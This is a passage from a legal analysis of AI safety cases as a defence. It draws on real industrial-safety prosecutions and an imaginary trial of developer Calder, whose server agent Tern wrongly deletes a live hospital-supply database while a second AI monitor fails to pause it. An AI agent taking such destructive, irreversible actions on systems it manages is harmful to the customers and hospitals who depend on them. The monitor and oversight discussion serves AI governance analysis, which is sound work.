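Coogee's lawyers offered the safety case as mitigation, in a long list that also included the company's training courses, weekly inspections and two full-time safety officers. They did not rely on a regulator's acceptance of it. Blokland agreed that the existing systems were relevant to the sentence but gave them limited weight because Coogee should have enforced its own standards. In her view, the company's system appeared to have largely failed, at least for work at height in tanks, and regular audits could have revealed that supervisors were signing incomplete permits.

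Coogee also cited *Collins v State Rail Authority of New South Wales* (1986), in which a court acquitted a railway because the failure was a single departure by staff from a long-standing and effective procedure for isolating electrical circuits. The reasoning resembles that in *Tesco*, and an AI developer with a good system and one careless employee would want to rely on it. Blokland distinguished the case because Coogee had admitted guilt, so a due diligence defence "has not arisen". She also thought *Collins* somewhat dated, because modern safety law puts more emphasis on making sure people follow the system.

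The company's response showed that the accident would have been easy to prevent. The next day, staff completed a new analysis that called for barriers, harnesses attached to a fixed line, better lighting, and enough seawater in the tank to reach just below the platform. Blokland gave Coogee credit for its later improvements, but observed that they also showed what it could have done earlier. An AI developer that installs a new monitor within a day of an accident should expect a prosecutor to ask why it didn't install the monitor before.

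Blokland considered a fine of A$200,000 appropriate, out of a possible A$550,000, and reduced it to A$180,000 for the early guilty plea.

### Brent Charlie: a temporary pipe

A company can also depart from its own plans without anyone deciding to. On Shell's Brent Charlie platform in the North Sea, a section of steel pipe installed for short-term use was due to be removed in 2010 but stayed in place and corroded. On 19 May 2017 it leaked 200 kilograms of gas and 1,550 kilograms of crude oil inside one of the platform's hollow concrete legs, according to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* (2025). Ventilation fans that should have limited the danger did not work properly because Shell had not maintained them either.

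The gas did not ignite, and HSE put the chance of ignition at less than 1 per cent. But 176 people were on board. If a fire would have killed them all, a 1 per cent chance of ignition would mean an expected loss of nearly two lives per leak of this kind, and replacing a pipe is cheap by comparison.

HSE found that deficiencies in Shell's safety management system had led to the leak. Prosecutors relied on regulations about preventing fires and explosions offshore, not on regulation 28, and Shell pleaded guilty to two charges. HSE's announcement does not mention the safety case. The sheriff, Ian Duguid, said Shell should have recognised that the pipe was unsuitable and replaced it.

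The choice of charges is understandable, because to use regulation 28, prosecutors would have had to identify a procedure in the safety case and prove that Shell had not followed it. Under a more direct duty, they could concentrate on the pipe and the fans. Prosecutors in an AI case might also prefer to prove that a safeguard was missing and leave the developer to raise its safety case.

Shell's temporary arrangement had a removal date, but nothing happened when it passed. AI companies also make temporary arrangements. Engineers might give an agent administrator access for a two-week test, or switch off a filter while they investigate a complaint. A safety case can require every such exception to have an owner and an expiry date, after which software removes it automatically.

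The court sentenced Shell in November 2025, more than eight years after the leak. Offshore operators need to keep audit reports and records of how they acted on them for only three years, so a company that kept them no longer than required could have discarded its best evidence long before the hearing. An AI developer should keep its records, and a working copy of each released model, for at least as long as it could be prosecuted.

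### Buncefield: a safety report as evidence for the prosecution

Onshore sites with large quantities of dangerous substances submit safety reports, the nearest equivalent to offshore safety cases. The Buncefield oil depot north of London had one. *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official report, describes how a storage tank there was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. Its gauge had stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. About 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded early the next morning. The blast injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened on a Sunday.

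Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture, was responsible for the site overall, but Total UK ran it from day to day. HOSL faced a charge that applied only to the site's operator, and it denied being the operator. Total had originally notified the authorities that Total was the operator, but a later safety report indicated that HOSL was.

HOSL asked the courts to stop the prosecution. According to the case summary *Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd v Regina*, the Court of Appeal refused in March 2010 because there was evidence that HOSL might be the operator and a jury should decide. The safety report, written to reassure a regulator, was part of that evidence. An AI safety case could likewise help prosecutors establish who was responsible under Slabe's offence, which requires them to prove that the defendant developed and deployed the system. That could matter if one company trained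 the model, another adapted it and a third ran it.

The safety report was not much use to the defence. A workshop group that studied the accident noted in the Joint Research Centre's *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018) that HOSL had not reviewed the report and had no staff of its own. HSE had not finished assessing the report either, apparently more than two years after receiving it, and the site had kept operating in the meantime. HOSL therefore could not have argued that the regulator had endorsed its precautions. AI developers are in a similar position under European rules, because they can release a model before the AI Office has reached a view on their report.

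After a four-month trial, the jury convicted HOSL of failing to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. It also convicted two contractors connected with the failed switch, TAV Engineering and Motherwell Control Systems. Total and British Pipeline Agency had already pleaded guilty. SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation* gives the penalties:

| Company | Plea to the safety charges | Fines, including pollution | Costs |
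|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Guilty | £3.6 million | £2.6 million |
| HOSL | Not guilty, convicted | £1.45 million | £1 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Guilty | £300,000 (pollution only) | £480,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Not guilty, convicted | £1,000 | £500 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Not guilty, convicted | £1,000 | £500 |

The two contractors were fined so little because one was dormant and the other was in liquidation. An AI start-up that closes after a disaster could receive a similarly small fine. *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* (Process Engineering, 2010) reports that the judge, David Calvert-Smith, accused the companies of "slackness" and inefficiency when sentencing them. The jury, as usual, did not explain its verdict.

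### Why no court has settled the question

There appears to be no reported trial in Britain or Australia in which a company's main defence was that it had followed an accepted safety case. The Longford jury considered a management system that no regulator had accepted, and the prosecution bore the burden of proof. At Buncefield, the known dispute about the safety report concerned who ran the site. Such a trial could have gone unreported, since Crown Court juries give no reasons and many of their verdicts attract little attention.

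Most of the companies plead guilty, so the court decides only the sentence. ConocoPhillips admitted three offences under safety regulations and then asked to appeal against its £3 million fine. The Court of Appeal refused because the fine was not arguably excessive, according to New Law Journal's summary of the ruling, *Sentence* (2016). HSE reported that Shell pleaded guilty to seven charges after a fire at its gas terminal at Bacton in Norfolk. Neither court had to consider whether the company could have proved that it took reasonable precautions.

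Companies have strong incentives to plead guilty. English sentencing guidelines allow a reduction of up to a third for a guilty plea at the first opportunity, so a company facing a £3 million fine can reduce it to £2 million. If the fine were all that mattered, the company should go to trial only if it thought its chance of acquittal was better than one in three. A trial would also bring months of bad publicity and large legal bills, and the company's engineers would have to answer questions in public about the weaknesses in the safety case.

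Even a successful defence might give later defendants little to rely on. The prosecution generally cannot appeal against a jury's acquittal, so the higher courts mostly hear appeals from convicted companies. Those courts explain why a defence failed or a fine was fair, and seldom describe precautions that were good enough.

The cases that reach court are also a biased sample. Regulators have limited resources and tend to prosecute where the failures are plain, such as a pipe left in place for seven years or a study that was never done. HSE might well decide not to charge a company that had an accident despite following a good safety case, so the record of convictions does not show that a safety case would fail as a defence.

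AI developers might be more willing to contest charges. A conviction under Slabe's offence would publicly condemn the developer for causing serious harm, and the developer could lose government contracts worth far more than the fine. A developer with a carefully kept safety case would therefore have good reason to plead not guilty, and its trial could be the first to test a safety case properly.

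## A worked trial of an imaginary AI developer

The trial in this section is imaginary because no court has yet tried an AI developer for failing to prevent harm. The developer (Calder), its agent (Tern), the customer (Brantwood) and every figure about them are also imaginary. The earlier court cases that the lawyers cite are real.

Businesses use Tern to look after their computer servers. It installs updates, closes old accounts and clears space on full disks, and it completes about two million of these tasks, called runs, a year. Brantwood supplies sterile surgical kits to 60 hospitals. One Saturday night, a Brantwood technician told Tern to free some space on a server. Tern deleted the live database that matched hospital orders to stock, mistaking it for an old copy. Brantwood's ordering and warehouse systems stopped working for nine days. Brantwood lost £28 million, and the hospitals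 lost another £12 million because they had to postpone operations.

Prosecutors charge Calder under an imaginary English statute that follows Slabe's outline and sets the threshold at £10 million in losses. Calder has 600 employees and a turnover of £300 million, so an exemption for small companies would not help it. The fraud offence in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* covers only organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. An AI offence with the same limits would not cover many start-ups.

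### Calder's safety case

Calder's risk owner signed the safety case six weeks before the release. It makes six claims.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tern can reach only the servers that the customer assigns to it. | A code review, and 1,000 failed attempts by outside testers to make it reach others |
| 2 | Tern deletes or shuts down a system that is in use in fewer than one run in 1,000. | 3,000 trial runs without such a mistake |
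| 3 | A second AI model, the monitor, pauses Tern before most destructive mistakes. | It caught 188 of 200 mistakes that engineers had planted |
| 4 | A Calder engineer looks at every pause within 10 minutes, day and night. | 640 pauses in a trial, the slowest of which took 9 minutes |
| 5 | Customers can restore a deleted system within a day, from backups that Tern cannot reach. | Access settings, and each customer's report of a restoration test |
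| 6 | Calder takes an industry-leading approach to safety. | A certificate for meeting a published management standard |

The safety case also lists rejected precautions. One entry concerns rehearsals, in which Tern would make each risky change on a copy of the customer's system first, and software would check that everything still worked. Calder's engineers estimated that rehearsals would cost £2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a £40 million loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The entry reads: "Rejected. Cost exceeds benefit."

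### The prosecution's case

The prosecution has to prove that Tern's conduct caused more than £10 million of losses, and that Calder developed and deployed Tern. Calder admits that it built and sold Tern, but argues that Brantwood's slow recovery caused most of the losses. But the imaginary statute requires only a material contribution to the losses, and server logs show that the command to delete the database came from Tern's account. The jury readily accepts this part of the prosecution's case.

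Nobody can explain why Tern mistook the database for an old copy, and if the court follows *Chargot*, the prosecution does not have to. But the prosecution in *Chargot* could not simply assert that a dangerous state of affairs existed. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *R v CHARGOT LTD (T/A CONTRACT SERVICES) & ORS* (2008), the overriding test was whether the defendants had fair notice of the claim against them. The prosecutor has therefore told Calder well before the trial that Tern should have rehearsed the deletion.

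Calder then bears both an evidential and a legal burden. The defendants in *AH Ltd* also bore both, according to Green and Moody's *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (2021). Calder's safety case and the testimony of two engineers easily meet the evidential burden, so the judge leaves the defence to the jury.

The judge admits the safety case as a business document. An outside evaluator received a copy the day before the release, which proves that nobody wrote it after the accident. The risk owner testifies to reading it and sending two parts back for more work. The engineers describe their tests, and a professor with no connection to Calder gives the opinion that its precautions were reasonable.

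### Cross-examination on the six claims

The prosecutor asks what would have shown each claim to be false, and whether anyone at Calder looked for it.

Claim 1 stands because none of the outside testers' attempts succeeded, and a single success would have refuted it. But it does not help much, because Brantwood had assigned the server to Tern.

Claim 3 also survives, and the jury hears that Calder reported the 12 mistakes its monitor missed. The prosecutor suggests that engineers plant obvious mistakes. The engineer who ran the test answers that half of the 200 planted mistakes were copies of ones that earlier versions had made with customers, and that the team examined the 12 misses and found no common cause.

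Claim 5 turned out to be false for Brantwood. The backup was intact, but the employees who knew how to restore it had left. Calder says that Brantwood had sent it a report of a successful restoration test. The High Court's *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside* (2007) sets out the consumer law rule that a defendant who relied on somebody else's information must show that this was reasonable, considering what they did to verify it and whether they had any reason to disbelieve it.

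Scott Kenworthy was the British agent for a German toy company, and the paint on one of its toy hammer benches contained too much lead and chromium. He had relied only on the company's assurance that its toys were safe, although he could have obtained its technical files free. The magistrates rejected his defence, but the High Court later quashed the conviction because the magistrates had overlooked a different part of the regulations. Calder did more than Kenworthy by asking for the test report. But the report was 18 months old, and asking for a new one every six months would have cost very little.

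Claim 6 fails after two questions. The risk owner cannot name anything that would have shown Calder's approach not to be industry-leading. The prosecutor then turns to the certificate. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases* summarises a 1995 case about a toy tricycle, in which a company relied on a report that its product met the relevant standard. The court held that meeting a published standard did not show that the product complied with the law. Calder's barrister sensibly tells the jury to ignore claim 6, but the jury may now wonder whether others at Calder also wrote claims they could not defend.

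### Three thousand clean trials

Claim 2 is specific, testable and probably true, but it proves much less than Calder hoped. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent. At two million real runs a year, that allows up to 2,000 wrongful deletions or shutdowns annually. The prosecutor also shows that only 300 of the trials involved deleting anything, so the upper limit for that kind of task is 1 per cent.

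British courts have already had to decide how much testing is enough. In one Oxfordshire County Council case, a company had imported toys with eyes that came off. It had inspected 114 toys from a batch of 80,000 and tested 18. The court held that the company had to prove its sample was statistically adequate and had not done so. Even if all 18 toys had passed, about 15 per cent of the batch could still have been faulty. In an earlier case, the crisp maker Golden Wonder successfully defended random checks on its bags because it filled 20 million a week and could not afford to weigh each one.

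Calder ran far more trials than the toy importer. But Lord Diplock said in *Tesco* that what a business must do depends partly on the gravity of the injury it is trying to prevent, and an underweight bag of crisps does hardly any harm. Calder would probably lose this argument on the trials alone.

Calder has better evidence from real use. The previous version of Tern completed a million runs with customers, and Calder knows of ten wrongful deletions, or one in 100,000 runs. At that rate, two million runs a year would produce 20 wrongful deletions. The monitor would miss 6 per cent of them, or 1.2 a year. The engineers judged that about 4 per cent of those would hit a system the customer could neither do without nor quickly restore. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.04 gives 0.048, which is roughly the 5 per cent in the record of rejected precautions.

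Based on the trials alone, the same calculation would have allowed nearly five such losses a year (2,000 × 0.06 × 0.04). The weakest figure is now the 4 per cent, which came from a discussion among three engineers. If the true figure was 10 per cent, the yearly chance of a £40 million loss was about 12 per cent.

### Whether the safety case described what was running

The safety case covers Tern 4.2, but Brantwood was using 4.2.3. The case allows small updates if the new version passes the same 3,000 trials and the risk owner signs a note. Calder produces three signed notes, so the update does not hurt its defence.

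The scope also covers servers in "offices, shops and warehouses" and excludes hospital equipment. Brantwood's server was in a warehouse. The prosecutor points out that 60 hospitals depended on it, and that Calder never asked customers whom they supplied. A jury could accept that the safety case covered this use and still think Calder should have asked, because the answer affects how large a loss Calder should have expected.

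The monitor matters more. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the relevant procedures are those a company had in place when the offence occurred. If an AI statute applied the same test at the time of the harm, it would not be enough that Calder's monitor worked on the day of the release.

The High Court's *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010) shows how closely a court may examine such a system. A corner shop sold a utility knife to two 15-year-olds who were working with trading standards officers. Staff were supposed to record every refused sale in a book. One assistant thought she refused about one sale a day, but she had made only one entry. A Crown Court judge and magistrates, sitting without a jury, found serious weaknesses in the book, the signs and the training, but said they were "just persuaded" to acquit.

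The prosecution appealed, and the High Court ordered a conviction. It held that due diligence includes making sure that the precautions remain adequate, as well as checking that staff follow them.

Bad records do not always defeat the defence, though. In the House of Lords case *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the shop manager had written "All special offers O.K." in a book that morning without checking the washing powder. He filled in the entries for earlier days that week only after an inspector had called about the complaint. Tesco still won because it had several layers of supervision above him, including a branch inspector who visited the shop every week and looked after only six to eight shops.

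Calder's log is automatic, so nobody could have filled it in later. It shows that the monitor was running that Saturday and paused Tern for two other customers, and that an engineer looked at both pauses within seven minutes. Managers planted a false alert every week to check that somebody responded. The monitor missed the deletion at Brantwood, but Calder had predicted that it would miss 6 per cent of mistakes.

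### The rehearsals that Calder rejected

The trial now depends on one entry in the safety case. Rehearsals would have cut the yearly chance of a £40 million loss by four percentage points, saving an expected £1.6 million. They would have cost £2 million, or 1.25 times that saving.

Calder's finance director testifies that the true cost was much higher, because building the rehearsal system would have cost £11 million in the first year. That would make the first-year ratio more than 7. But HSE averages costs and benefits over the whole analysis period. Over ten years, the £11 million build cost and running costs of £900,000 a year average £2 million a year before discounting.

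The prosecutor makes a correction too, because HSE subtracts any savings to the company from the cost of a precaution. Rehearsals would also have prevented smaller mistakes, for which Calder paid customers £400,000 a year in refunds. Subtracting this brings the net cost down to £1.6 million and the ratio to exactly 1.

Calder's best reply is that the factors in UKOPA's copy of HSE's checklist start just above 1, so even a cost 1.25 times the benefit might sometimes be grossly disproportionate. That argument could work for a tiny risk, but not for a one in twenty chance each year of a £40 million loss. The entry also hurts Calder under section 40, because "cost exceeds benefit" is the wrong test. It shows that the risk owner never asked whether the cost was grossly disproportionate.

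A month after the accident, Calder introduced rehearsals for all its customers. The prosecutor mentions this several times. The High Court held in the knife case that adding a precaution afterwards does not by itself defeat the defence, and the judge tells the jury so.

### The verdict under each wording

If the statute requires "reasonable procedures", the jury probably acquits. *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 (ECCTA)*, a January 2026 briefing, lists what organisations need for the fraud defence, including commitment from the top, training, risk assessment, due diligence and regular review. Calder can show all of these. The government has also published guidance for fraud, which *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (Miller, 2025) discusses, but Calder's jury has no equivalent for AI. Some jurors might still think that no reasonable company would leave other people with that much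 risk to save £2 million a year.

Under "all reasonable precautions and all due diligence", the case could go either way, though Calder loses if the jury finds the two sides equally convincing. The High Court said that a defendant must take all reasonable precautions, not every possible one. Rehearsals cost slightly more than they were worth, so Calder can argue that they were possible but not reasonable. But courts expect more of large businesses. In a case about pencils that contained too much heavy metal, the judges held that Boots should have tested samples, although they might not have expected a village shop to do so.

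Calder is guilty under section 40 because a ratio of 1.25, or 1, is not gross disproportion. Slabe writes that a lab which takes safety seriously enough "would have little to worry about". That seems too optimistic under this wording, because Calder tested its agent, monitored it and kept honest records, and would still be convicted.

If rehearsals had cost £20 million a year, the ratio would be 12.5, above 10, the highest factor in HSE's rules of thumb, and Calder would probably not be guilty under any of the three wordings. Section 40 would still leave Calder with two difficulties. First, if the engineers' 4 per cent should have been 10 per cent, the expected saving rises to £3.84 million and the ratio falls to about 5. Second, the prosecutor might suggest rehearsing only the deletion of databases. If that cost a tenth as much and brought half the benefit, its ratio would be 2.5 (£2 million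 ÷ £0.8 million), and Calder's calculation for the full system would not rebut the suggestion.

### Changing one fact at a time

The last four rows of the table start from the £20 million version, because Calder would probably win that version if nothing else changed. An asterisk marks a result on which reasonable judges could differ.

| Facts | "Reasonable procedures" | "All reasonable precautions and all due diligence" | "Not reasonably practicable to do more" |
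|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals cost £2 million (ratio 1.25) | Not guilty* | Either* | Guilty |
| Rehearsals cost £20 million (ratio 12.5) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty* |
| Sound safety case, but Calder did not follow it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Calder followed it, but it was wrong about a knowable hazard | Not guilty* | Guilty | Guilty |
| Calder followed it, but it was wrong about a hazard nobody could reasonably have known | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty* |
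| Mostly boilerplate, but good precautions | Not guilty* | Guilty* | Not guilty* |

Calder stopped following its safety case six weeks before the accident, when its managers cut the night shift to save money. The monitor paused Tern before it deleted the database, but nobody checked why, and after an hour the software let Tern continue. Calder cannot argue that a night shift was impracticable, because it had been running one.

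The closest real case is the Court of Appeal's *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024). In March 2018 Exolum suspected a leak at a temporary clamp on a buried fuel pipe. Its own policy in that situation was to lower the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel. Its managers decided not to, and sent contractors to dig down to the pipe while it held petrol at about 55 times atmospheric pressure. They kept to that decision after a test found pure petrol beside the clamp, and again after the project manager phoned to report a strong smell.

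The leak was only a drip and nobody was hurt, but the jury unanimously convicted Exolum under the *Health and Safety at Work Act*. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal against the conviction but cut the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million, partly because this was an isolated misjudgement by an otherwise responsible company.

Calder might also face claims from customers who relied on its promise of a night shift. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "policy washing" for adopting an AI policy without putting it into practice, and treats this as possible misleading conduct.

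The result could be different if Calder had kept the night shift and one engineer had disobeyed clear instructions by ignoring the alert. A coal merchant won a similar case in 1984 after its driver deliberately disobeyed written orders and delivered short weight. The argument that an employee disobeyed instructions would be strongest under the second wording, which comes from the same kind of consumer law.

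Calder's safety case is wrong about a hazard that Calder could have known about. Tern treats a database as unused if nobody has opened it for 24 hours, and the safety case assumes that every live database is opened more often than that. Brantwood's warehouse closes at weekends, so its live database can go unopened for longer. Any warehouse manager could have told Calder about weekend closures, and making Tern wait a week would have imposed almost no burden.

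The Court of Appeal considered hazards of this kind in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), a case about a worker who died in a sweet-making machine. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes Lord Justice Hughes as saying that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Calder's barrister relies instead on a 2017 manslaughter appeal, *Rose v Regina*, in which the court held that foreseeability depends on what a person could foresee at the time of the breach, not on what they would have learned by doing their duty. The barrister argues that Calder could not have foreseen the problem because it had never tested Tern over a weekend.

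The prosecutor has the better argument. Under the second and third wordings, the jury must decide whether testing Tern over a weekend, or asking a customer, was itself a precaution Calder should have taken. A jeweller lost a case in 1970 because nobody had put a "waterproof" watch in a glass of water before selling it. Calder has a real chance only under the first wording, because its procedures could be reasonable as a whole even though they missed one hazard.

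Suppose Calder's safety case was wrong because a fault in a popular database program made some live databases report that they were empty. The program's maker did not know about the fault, and nobody had published anything about it. Calder should win, because it could not have foreseen the danger. Lord Justice Hughes found it difficult to see how a company could practicably avoid a danger that was not foreseeable.

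But Calder has to prove more than its own ignorance. In *Exolum*, the Court of Appeal treated the existence of a foreseeable risk as an objective fact, so it did not matter that senior managers had not expected a significant leak. Calder would need evidence from the program's maker and other developers that they had not known either.

The prosecutor will also describe the hazard more broadly, as an agent acting on false information from other software, which any engineer could foresee. Veal doubts that many risks are wholly unforeseeable when people think about them in general terms. If the judge accepted the broader description, the jury could consider under section 40 whether a cheap, general safeguard, such as keeping every deleted database for a week, was reasonably practicable.

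**Boilerplate.** Calder ran the same trials and had the same monitor and night shift, but its safety case is 40 pages of text like claim 6 and does not mention rehearsals. Its engineers have to prove from code, logs and memory that Calder took these precautions. They probably can, and that may be enough under a "reasonable procedures" standard.

Section 40 is usually the hardest of the three wordings, but here it may be easier than the second, due diligence. Section 40 concerns whether doing more was reasonably practicable, and an expert can show at trial that rehearsals would have cost £20 million a year, even if nobody at Calder had worked that out before. Due diligence concerns how carefully the company behaved. A jury could reasonably decide that a company which never considered rehearsals was not diligent, even though it would have been right to reject them. Another jury might acquit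 because it was more impressed by the engineers than by the paperwork.
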